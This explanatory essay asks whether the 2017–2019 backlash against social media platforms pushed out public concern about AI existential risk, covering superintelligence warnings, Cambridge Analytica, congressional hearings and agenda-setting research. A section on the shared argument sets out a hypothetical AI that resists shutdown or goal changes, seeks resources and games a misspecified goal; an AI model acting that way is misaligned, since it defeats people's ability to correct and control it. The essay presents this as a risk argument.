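# The 2017–2019 backlash against social media and public concern about AI existential risk

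## What were the superintelligence warnings of 2014–2015, and what was the techlash?

The techlash was the public, press and political backlash against large technology companies, strongest from 2017 to 2019. Much of the anger was at platforms, which are companies or services such as Facebook or YouTube that host and rank what their users post. A few years earlier, in 2014 and 2015, newspapers reported warnings from several famous scientists and executives that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. They were concerned about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

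The techlash came soon after the superintelligence warnings and concerned some of the same companies. Did it take attention away from the danger of superintelligence, change what people meant by dangerous AI, or leave the older concern largely unchanged?

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 were about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) separated such risks from "endurable" ones, global disasters that humanity could survive and recover from. Even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as endurable, horrible as Bostrom thought it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. A manipulated election or a leak of personal data is far from an existential risk unless it sets off something irreversible. So a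 person could take both superintelligence and Facebook seriously and still regard them as separate subjects.

### The first wave of warnings

Before 2014, superintelligence risk was mostly the concern of a handful of small institutes. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, ranked roughly by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down.

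The idea reached a much wider readership in May 2014, when Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) wrote an article for The Independent, which ran it with Stephen Hawking's name in the headline. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the other three were physicists. Prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about machine intelligence, they urged readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it "might also be the last". If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, but they thought people were treating AI in more or less this way.

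They also listed the dangers in the order they expected them: weapons that choose their own targets, economic upheaval from automation, and machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it" and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". The article doesn't mention social media. The closest it comes is a remark that a future machine might out-manipulate human leaders on its own, with no company or political campaign behind it.

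Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July. He argued that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals, and that people should work out how to make it safe before building it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

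On 24 October 2014, answering audience questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Live Science headlined its story *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* (2014), and TIME used *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014). Neither headline included his comment about regulation. Live Science also reported that Musk had invested in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain, as had Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. In December, Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

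### The argument they shared

Russell said the worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. Such a machine could harm people without hating them. Suppose a system can affect many features of the world, but the goal its designers wrote down mentions only some of them. The system has no reason to protect the others, and will sacrifice any of them for a slight gain in the features that count. It "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", as Russell (2014) put it in *Of myths and moonshine*. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible for them even though the system did exactly what its instructions required. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked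 for.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives a harmless household example of the same error. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner should ask for a clean floor. If the designer instead tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, its best plan is to keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

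The owner of such a vacuum cleaner would switch it off and correct the goal, but that remedy may not always be available. A system that selects whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being shut down or given a new goal, since either would stop it from completing the task. A sufficiently capable system "would rationally avoid these changes", Russell and colleagues wrote, even if no engineer had given it a survival instinct. It would also tend to gather resources and information, since these help with almost any task. Bostrom (2012) had argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring better goals, and that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. A system that combined a wrong goal, resistance to correction and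 superhuman ability could cause human extinction. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

The argument holds only if someone builds systems that pursue goals in this way and makes them capable enough for their resistance to succeed. Many computer scientists in 2015 doubted the second condition. In 2009, a panel of the main American AI association had reported "overall skepticism" about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and sustained run of self-improvement. Russell and colleagues quoted that verdict and answered it with a comparison to home insurance, arguing that the chance of success in building such systems need only be more than negligible to justify spending a modest sum on research. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard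 conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. That anecdote shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence in particular. The insurance argument is better because it depends on a much weaker claim.

### The open letter and the newspapers

In early January 2015, about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico for a private conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that worked to reduce existential risks, hosted the conference and invited no reporters. On 11 January the institute published an open letter that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed, according to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number of signatories later passed 8,000. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's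 AI laboratory, and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015) was milder than Musk's warning about a demon, and it did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The signatories predicted huge benefits, mentioned "potential pitfalls" and recommended more research because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark accompanied the letter. It began with jobs, the legal liability of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and discussed superintelligence only at the end of its long-term section.

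The headlines gave a different impression of the open letter. Statt's (2015) article for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though one that was decades away. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* (2015), although the signatories had asked for research to expand.

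Popular Science replied the same week with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which accused both outlets of turning an even-handed document into a horror story without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. The article said reporters had padded their stories with old quotations from Musk and Hawking, who had become "the collective voice of AI panic" though neither was an AI researcher. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that its purpose was to calm the hysteria and raise more immediate concerns, such as mortgage lenders' software digging too far into applicants' data. He said superintelligence was one thing to worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that the press had written about almost nothing else.

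The complaint was fair about the headlines but not about much of the other coverage. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a report on the site Phys.org, soberly described the letter as a call for attention to safety and ethics. Even the BBC story, below its headline, was largely about unemployment and limiting the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure broke down, until it came to Hawking's December interview. Nor had journalists invented the fear of extinction. On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported, and said in a video that it was possible to construct scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". Popular Science then added an update in which the writer admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence. Some of the people behind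 the letter thought AI might destroy civilisation, while others thought this was a question for a few theorists, and they had agreed on a text that both groups could sign.

Press interest depended heavily on a couple of celebrities, so it could fade when they moved on to other subjects, regardless of what else was in the news. The headlines are also mainly evidence of salience, which is how prominent an issue is in the news or in people's minds, rather than of how worried people are when asked. Someone may read ten stories about killer machines and find the idea silly, while a person who rarely thinks about AI may still tell a pollster that it frightens her.

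### Where the word "techlash" came from

The backlash against technology companies was called the "tech-lash" before any of these warnings appeared. In *The coming tech-lash*, published in November 2013, the Economist columnist Adrian Wooldridge predicted a "peasants' revolt against the sovereigns of cyberspace" for the following year (Wooldridge, 2013). He argued that the geeks had become ordinary plutocrats. Mark Zuckerberg owned 29.3% of Facebook, whereas Exxon Mobil's largest single investor controlled 0.04% of its stock. Google was worth about six times as much as General Motors but employed around a fifth as many people. Wooldridge also wrote that the companies avoided taxes, hired large numbers of lobbyists and had handed data to the US National Security Agency. He did not mention misinformation, foreign interference in elections or any danger from AI.

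The mood was not new either. Salon's *New York Times: Hey, look, a tech backlash!* (2013) teased the New York Times that same month for discovering a story that had been "cocktail party chatter" around San Francisco since at least October 2012. Much of that local anger was about what technology money was doing to the city. O'Toole's *techlash* (2019), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the one known earlier use of the word, from Advertising Age in 2000, where it meant a dislike or distrust of all things digital. That use seems to have been isolated.

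Five years after Wooldridge's column, the word had lost its hyphen and come to cover different complaints. Oxford Languages shortlisted "techlash" for its 2018 word of the year, which went to "toxic". It traced the term to The Economist and judged that after several years of waiting "in 2018 the storm truly hit". Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) treats data privacy as the central concern. Its main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns used data harvested from millions of Facebook profiles. It also mentions disinformation, monopoly and the effect of social media on mental health, but not Parker's wedding or the tax bills from Wooldridge's column.

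So the techlash began before the American election of November 2016. People already resented the companies' wealth and power, and the election and the scandals after it spread that resentment to more people and gave them something more frightening to object to. The superintelligence warnings also gained their first large audience while this backlash against Silicon Valley was under way but still small. At that size, at least, the backlash did not keep the warnings out of the newspapers.

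### Three readings

There are three ways to describe what the larger backlash then did to concern about AI existential risk.

The first reading is absorption, in which the techlash took attention that AI existential risk would otherwise have had, because Facebook took up newspapers' limited space and legislators' limited time. The second is reframing, in which worry about AI continued but came to mean worry about data harvesting, manipulation and corporate power. Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects, causes or remedies stand out over others. Hawking and colleagues contrasted two such frames for AI in 2014, who controls it and whether anyone can. Under this reading, the public moved from the second question to the first without losing interest in AI. The third reading is independence, in which the two worries rose and fell for separate reasons and would have followed much the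 same course without each other.

More than one of these may be true, of different groups. Reporters might have dropped superintelligence for Facebook while alignment researchers carried on as before. Absorption is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about how much attention AI risk would have received without the platform scandals. A drop in stories about superintelligence after 2015 would not be enough evidence, since the same drop would follow if Musk and Hawking had stopped giving reporters quotes. The drop would also have to coincide with the scandals, and the lost attention would have to have moved to coverage of the platforms.

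## How did elections and data harvesting make platforms the main worry about technology?

The platform scandals began in the second half of 2016, about eighteen months after the open letter from Puerto Rico. British voters chose to leave the European Union on 23 June, and Americans elected Donald Trump on 8 November. Both results surprised most commentators. Afterwards many of them asked whether Facebook, where a large share of voters got some of their news, could help explain what had happened.

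### "Fake news" in 2016

Vote Leave painted its best-known claim, that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, on the side of a bus, and British arguments about false campaign claims were not at first about technology. The American election made "fake news" a concern about platforms. A week after the vote, Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News reported that in the last three months of the campaign the 20 most popular false election stories on Facebook had drawn about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, compared with about 7.4 million for the 20 most popular stories from major news sites. One of the false stories was that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that such stories had influenced the election, but said in September 2017 that he regretted the remark.

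Silverman had counted clicks on buttons, which people press for many reasons. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017), the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow tried to estimate the effect on votes more directly. From a survey taken after the election, they estimated that the average American adult had seen and remembered about one fake story, or perhaps several. They calculated that if a fake story was as persuasive as a television campaign advertisement, the stories in their database would have changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. Their estimate was available within months of the election but had little influence on the public argument.

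### How many people the Russian posts reached

The complaint became more serious in 2017, when Facebook disclosed that a Russian company had been posing as Americans on its site. The company, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, had run fake accounts and bought advertisements. Lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter testified about this at three congressional hearings on 31 October and 1 November.

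Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, testified that the agency had set up 120 pages and posted on them between January 2015 and August 2017. According to an Associated Press report published by PBS, Facebook estimated that it had put these posts directly into the feeds of roughly 29 million people, and that likes, comments and shares may have brought the total to 126 million. Stretch added that many of those people might have missed the posts by not logging in that day or by scrolling past. When Senator Jack Reed asked whether Facebook would notify the people affected, Stretch said he was not sure it could identify them, because the company had modelled the number instead of counting. Fortune (2017) reported that critics found this hard to believe, since Facebook's business depends on tracking its users' clicks.

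The 126 million figure was an estimate of how many people had at least one such post in their feeds over more than two years. Stretch also said that the agency's posts made up about one in every 23,000 pieces of content in Americans' feeds, a figure that far fewer newspapers repeated. The agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, while the Clinton and Trump campaigns together spent $81 million on Facebook advertising before election day.

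Estimates of how many people had seen the content tended to grow as they were repeated. The Times of Israel's *'We must do better,' social media giants tell Congress* reported that up to 288 million people had seen 1.4 million automated tweets. Twitter's figure was for impressions, the number of times a tweet appeared on a screen, and one heavy user could account for hundreds of them. In the U.S. Senate's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019), the official record of an April 2018 hearing, Senator Dianne Feinstein said that an estimated 157 million Americans had seen the Russian agency's content. That is the sum of Facebook's separate estimates for Facebook posts (126 million), Instagram posts (20 million) and paid advertisements (11 million), so it counts anyone in two of the groups twice.

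The operation was real, and Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, indicted the agency and 13 Russians over it in February 2018. But a reader of the headlines would have thought that Russian propaganda had saturated the election, and the testimony did not support that.

### How one quiz exposed 87 million profiles

On 17 March 2018, The Observer in London and The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. Facebook soon raised the estimate to as many as 87 million. Nobody had broken into Facebook's computers. Zuckerberg told the Senate that "the system basically worked as it was designed" and that the design was bad.

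In 2007 Facebook opened its site to outside developers. People who signed in to an outside app could share some of their friends' information with it as well as their own. Zuckerberg's examples were harmless, such as a calendar that showed friends' birthdays. Friends could block this sharing in their privacy settings, but only if they knew the setting existed, and nobody asked them when their data was shared.

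In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality-quiz app that used this permission. About 300,000 people installed it, many of whom were paid a few dollars to do so. The terms they accepted, which are reproduced in the U.S. Senate record, let Kogan's company collect the names, demographics, status updates and "likes" of the user "and of your network". Senator John Thune calculated that each installation exposed nearly 300 other people. The company then passed data to Cambridge Analytica for a reported $800,000.

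Facebook forbade developers to sell user data, but Kogan claimed the right to sell it in his app's terms. When Senator Richard Blumenthal produced the terms at the hearing, Zuckerberg said he had never seen them and that the company's app review team should have caught the conflict. Sandy Parakilas, who had led the enforcement of Facebook's data rules for outside apps in 2011 and 2012, explained in a letter to Blumenthal that such rules meant little because the company could not see where data went once it left Facebook's servers. He could not recall the company inspecting a single developer's stored data in his sixteen months there.

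Cambridge Analytica wanted the data for psychological targeting. The idea came from academic work, above all a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who had shown that a person's Facebook likes could predict traits such as political party and, less accurately, personality. The steps were roughly these:

1. Quiz-takers answered a questionnaire that scored them on five personality traits, such as neuroticism and openness.
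2. A statistical model learned which likes went with which scores.
3. The model used the likes of the quiz-takers' friends to guess scores for people who had never taken the quiz.
4. The firm matched those people to voter records.
5. A campaign could then send each type of voter a different advertisement.

In a talk in New York in September 2016, Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, described how he would defend gun ownership to different voters. He would show an anxious voter a burglar breaking a window, and show a more traditional and agreeable voter a father and son hunting at sunset. He claimed the firm held four or five thousand pieces of data on every adult in the United States.

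Much of this had been public for years. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Kogan had passed on the data. Facebook removed his app and asked everyone involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it told neither its users nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, and the story faded. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had used the same permission to collect data about its supporters' friends. As Senator Chuck Grassley reminded the hearing, the campaign's digital director had called its app "the most groundbreaking piece of technology developed for this campaign". Obama's supporters, unlike Kogan's quiz-takers, knew they were dealing with a campaign, but in both cases their friends did not know what was happening. Journalists in 2012 had mostly written about how clever the technique was.

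By 2018, people's beliefs about Facebook had changed. The same practice that had looked ingenious under Obama, and had made a minor story in 2015, now seemed to explain how Trump had won. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee turned whistleblower, also gave reporters a vivid first-hand account. Public alarm about platforms depended on events around the technology at least as much as on the technology itself, which is useful to know when comparing it with the fear of superintelligence.

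### What senators asked Zuckerberg about AI

Zuckerberg testified at a joint hearing of two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 and before a House committee the next day. Senator Thune noted that nearly half the Senate was questioning a single chief executive, and that about 45% of American adults got at least some of their news from Facebook. Each senator had five minutes. Zuckerberg apologised for fake news, foreign interference, hate speech and the misuse of data. He said he had been wrong to see Facebook's job as just building tools, without also making sure people used them well.

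AI came up repeatedly, usually because Zuckerberg offered it as the remedy. He said that when he started Facebook in his dormitory, no software could judge what people posted, so the company relied on users to complain. Now it was building AI tools to find bad material before users reported it. He said these tools had already removed tens of thousands of fake accounts around the French, German and Alabama elections of 2017, and that AI would also help screen out discriminatory advertisements and fake news. Hate speech was harder because it depends on the nuances of each language, and he thought useful tools for it were five to ten years away. Meanwhile, Facebook was enlarging its security and moderation staff, which he expected to exceed 20,000 by the end of the year.

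Zuckerberg's best statistic was that AI systems had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaida material that Facebook took down before any person reported it. That figure covers only what the company removed, so it doesn't measure how much it missed. Senator Patrick Leahy cited a post from Myanmar calling for the death of a Muslim journalist. He said it had passed through Facebook's detection system and came down only after repeated attempts and the involvement of local civil society groups. Zuckerberg replied that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers.

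The senators who objected to the AI remedy mostly feared that it would arrive too late or be too effective. Christopher Coons said the country could not wait five years for software to remove housing discrimination from the site. Ben Sasse worried that a single powerful company would police opinions that Americans ought to be free to argue about, and Zuckerberg agreed that automatic screening would raise "massive questions for society". Jeff Flake assumed that AI would have to do most of the screening, since Facebook could never hire enough people.

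Gary Peters of Michigan did raise AI as a danger in its own right. He told Zuckerberg that AI was "not without its risks", that it could be very hard to find out how a learning system reached a decision, and that such systems could discriminate and make discrimination worse if their makers were careless. Zuckerberg conceded that many of Facebook's systems "make decisions in ways that people do not really understand". He said he did not want that to be true in ten or twenty years, and mentioned a team working on AI ethics. In a later written answer, Facebook cited its membership of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, and listed safety, fairness, transparency and accountability as its principles.

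Researchers who fear superintelligence share Peters's interest in why a system does what it does. But he was concerned about unfair treatment by systems already in use, and the exchange did not cover what might happen if a far more capable system resisted correction. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked about American immigration officials who wanted to use social media to predict which visa applicants would commit crimes. She doubted that anyone could do this, and the danger, as with Peters's concern, was in what an institution would do with an unreliable prediction.

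These exchanges fit the reframing account better than the idea that AI simply disappeared from politics, since AI came up throughout the afternoon. But Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in describing it as the solution, because a company that can clean up its own site with software has less need of a regulator. Most of the senators who discussed AI accepted his description and argued about timing and fairness.

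The House hearing on 11 April covered much of the same ground. Greg Walden, the committee's Republican chairman, said he wanted to look beyond Facebook at the relationship between technology companies and their users, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Pushes Zuckerberg for Answers on User Data Protection* (2018). Zuckerberg disclosed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained his own data, according to Hendry's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies before House committee* (2018). Republicans pressed him on whether Facebook's staff and algorithms were silencing conservatives, The Washington Times (2018) reported. That complaint, unrelated to Russia or Kogan, gave the party that had won in 2016 its own reason to distrust the platforms. Facebook later told the Senate that the two hearings had produced more than 2,000 written questions. Another Senate subcommittee took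 up the subject on 19 June, in the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners* (2025).

### The British inquiry and the $5 billion penalty

Britain's House of Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport, led by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, had been investigating fake news since 2017. Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before it. In November 2018 Collins invited members of eight other countries' parliaments to a joint session in London, where they photographed the empty chair left for Zuckerberg.

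In its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, published in February 2019, the committee wrote that companies like Facebook should not be able to behave like "digital gangsters" and called for a compulsory code of ethics enforced by an independent regulator. The MPs could say less about whether any of this had decided the Brexit vote. The government told them it had seen no evidence that foreign disinformation had succeeded in influencing a British election or referendum. In July 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee pointed out that the government had not looked for such evidence in the referendum.

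The FTC imposed the largest punishment. In 2011 Facebook had settled an earlier case with the agency by promising to get users' clear consent before sharing their data beyond what their privacy settings allowed. At the Senate hearing, Jerry Moran asked how 300,000 people could have consented on behalf of 87 million. Zuckerberg maintained that everyone had agreed to the system when they joined Facebook. The FTC sided with Moran. On 24 July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty and alleged, among other things, that Facebook had not told users plainly enough that their friends' apps could collect posts they had limited to friends.

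The penalty was almost twenty times the largest that any government had previously imposed for privacy violations, and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The settlement also required the company to create a privacy committee on its board. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook its reason to collect so much data. The FTC had punished a failure of consent, which it could document. Neither the penalty nor the promise Facebook had broken concerned elections, so the FTC did not need to show that the data had changed any votes.

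### The fall in public opinion

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans before and after these events whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. In 2015, 71% said positive and 17% said negative. By 2019, the figures were 50% and 33%.

That is a large drop in four years, and it occurred among both Republicans and Democrats, though the two parties seem to have had partly different grievances. In a separate Pew survey in 2018, 72% of Americans and 85% of Republicans thought it likely that social media companies deliberately censored political views they disliked. Two readings four years apart cannot show when the fall happened or whether Cambridge Analytica caused it. The question used for those readings also didn't mention AI, and a person could have turned against Facebook without changing their mind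 about intelligent machines. Half the public still thought the industry did more good than harm.

### Did any of it change votes?

The British Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, led the most thorough investigation of Cambridge Analytica. Her office seized the firm's computers and examined some 700 terabytes of data. In her closing letter to Parliament in October 2020, she reported that the firm had used Facebook data to predict personality and had handled personal information badly. But she judged that its methods were mostly standard and used widely available software, and that it had exaggerated in claiming to hold thousands of pieces of data on every American adult. Some of its own staff had privately doubted that the predictions were any good. She found no evidence that the firm had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party.

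In 2018 Kogan told colleagues that his own predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. By then he had a strong interest in playing down their accuracy, though the firm had had an equally strong interest in promoting it when looking for clients. Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim of The New York Times had already reported in March 2017 that the firm's executives admitted they had not used personality targeting in Trump's general election campaign, but coverage a year later rarely mentioned that admission.

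There is some evidence that personality targeting works. In Facebook experiments that reached about 3.5 million people, described in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues found that advertisements matched to personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But those advertisements were for products such as cosmetics and a crossword app, and buying cosmetics is a smaller step than changing one's vote. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political messages in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). In one of their two studies, choosing messages to suit the recipient was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, mostly on one of two policy issues. Using more than one fact about a person gave no further gain. If that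 holds generally, a campaign gets most of the benefit from a single fact such as party membership, which American campaigns can often look up without collecting personality data.

People's choice of president is harder to influence than their opinion on a single policy. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for was zero. The most direct test of platform advertising is *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), for which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company. They studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group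 for six weeks. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or polarisation. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to people who already supported the candidate, often to ask for money.

The Russian posts also seem to have had little effect. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Gregory Eady and colleagues matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with surveys they took before and after the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that the people who saw most of the posts were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about four posts a day in their feed from Russian accounts and 106 from national news organisations. The researchers found no meaningful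 relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

There are two good reasons not to treat the matter as closed. First, Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by fewer than 80,000 votes in all. An effect of a few tenths of a percentage point could have mattered there, and a survey of 1,500 people would not detect it. Second, Russia did more than post on social media. Hackers from its military intelligence service stole emails from the Democrats, and Zuckerberg's written testimony described how accounts linked to the hackers had used invented identities to pass stolen material to journalists. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian interference had probably helped to elect Trump. Much of her case rests on how American news organisations covered the stolen emails,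 which studies of Facebook and Twitter posts do not test.

The popular belief in 2018 that a firm had used psychological profiles of most of the country to steer voters one by one is very probably false. The privacy violation and the Russian campaign were real, but people's belief in their power came largely from Nix's sales talk and from reach figures that few reporters examined closely. Denham's letter and most of the careful studies appeared after 2019, too late to affect how reporters and legislators divided their attention during the techlash.

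## How could one public worry push out another?

Whether one public worry pushes out another depends on what is scarce, which might be newspaper space, legislators' time or people's capacity for fear, and on which subject gets less of it. Social scientists have argued about both questions since the early 1970s, mostly using wars, recessions and climate change as examples. The senators who questioned Mark Zuckerberg one afternoon in April 2018 could not spend that time on other subjects, but few would otherwise have spent it discussing superintelligence, so the hearing does not show that they lost interest in it.

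### Limited room on the agenda

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues they thought most important. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) compared the voters' answers with how prominently local and national news had covered the same issues, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw called this influence agenda-setting, meaning that news coverage affects which subjects people consider important, whatever opinions they form about them.

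A match between two rankings can't show which caused the other, since editors may follow their readers' interests. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder therefore spliced extra stories about a chosen problem, such as weaknesses in America's defences, into recordings of the evening news and showed them to volunteers over several days. The volunteers generally came to rate that problem as more important.

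So if newspapers stopped writing about superintelligence, people would probably think about it less. But why would newspapers stop? The economist Anthony Downs gave one answer in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), where he argued that most domestic problems pass through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
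3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. They become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it.
5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, though the agencies and programmes set up to deal with it usually survive.

Downs noted that by the time a problem reaches the fourth stage, a newer one is usually entering its second and attracting people because it is novel. In his account, the newer problem mostly draws people who were already losing interest in the old one. A graph would show the old worry falling as the new one rose, just as it would if the new one had pushed it out.

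Superintelligence fits Downs's issue-attention cycle poorly. Downs expected the cycle to apply to problems that harm a minority, such as poverty, and superintelligence was not harming anyone in 2015. The "dramatic series of events" that begins the second stage consisted of remarks by famous people. The subject may never have fully left the first stage, in which case the public had little enthusiasm to lose. Social media platforms fit much better, because the data collection that people resented also paid for a free service they liked.

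Downs also anticipated the reframing account when he wrote that important aspects of a faded problem "may become attached to some other problem" that later dominates public debate. He said little about how this happens, and critics have since complained that his cycle neglects how linked issues raise or suppress attention to one another. Another part of his account has held up better. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood compared public concern with the activity of American government organisations and found that the activity peaked either when concern did or just afterwards. Officials can therefore still be busy with a subject after the public has lost interest.

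The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) emphasized competition more than boredom. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* they described newspapers, legislatures, courts and charities as "public arenas", each with a finite "carrying capacity" for problems. Even a serious problem needs people to promote it and a steady supply of drama to win a place. Success in one arena helps it in others, as when a newspaper investigation leads to a hearing that produces more newspaper stories. Cambridge Analytica went through that loop within a month. Climate scientists' warnings, by contrast, had attracted little public attention in the United States for years until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

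Hilgartner and Bosk thought problems compete at two levels. Different problems compete for space, and different descriptions of the same problem compete to become the accepted one. Superintelligence would lose at the first level if it were absorbed, and at the second if it were reframed.

### Zhu's equation

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu tried to measure how issues compete for space. He argued that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain attention only at the expense of others. He noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of The New York Times usually had room for seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters had increased the amount of news, but he doubted that they had increased how much the audience could take in. Even when pollsters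 let people list as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

His model describes how public concern about an issue changes from one period to the next:

ΔP = b · Σ(M × Q) − c · Σ(N × P)

P is the percentage of people who call the issue the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in P. M is the amount of news about the issue. Q is the percentage who name a rival issue, and N is the amount of news about that rival. The sums cover all the rivals, and the variables on the right-hand side are from the previous period. b and c are positive constants to be estimated from data.

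Zhu called the first term "recruitment". News about an issue attracts people who had been worried about something else, and the more such people there are, the more it can attract. The second term is "defection", in which news about rival issues draws away people who cared about the original one.

Because defection depends on N multiplied by P, the same rival coverage draws ten times as many people away from an issue that 20% of people name as from one that 2% name. Very few Americans would have named AI as the country's most important problem in 2015, so the platform scandals could draw almost nobody away from it directly. They could have a larger effect through M, because if reporters busy with Facebook wrote fewer stories about superintelligence, fewer new people would become concerned about AI. On Zhu's model, absorption would mostly have meant growth that never happened, which is much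 harder to find in a poll than a decline.

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted each week's stories on the front page of The New York Times and on the three networks' evening news, and measured public concern using 16 national polls. The deficit and the war competed. War news drew public concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as fighting approached, and deficit news drew it back around the government shutdown in October. The two effects were about equally strong, at 0.53 for deficit news and 0.47 for war news.

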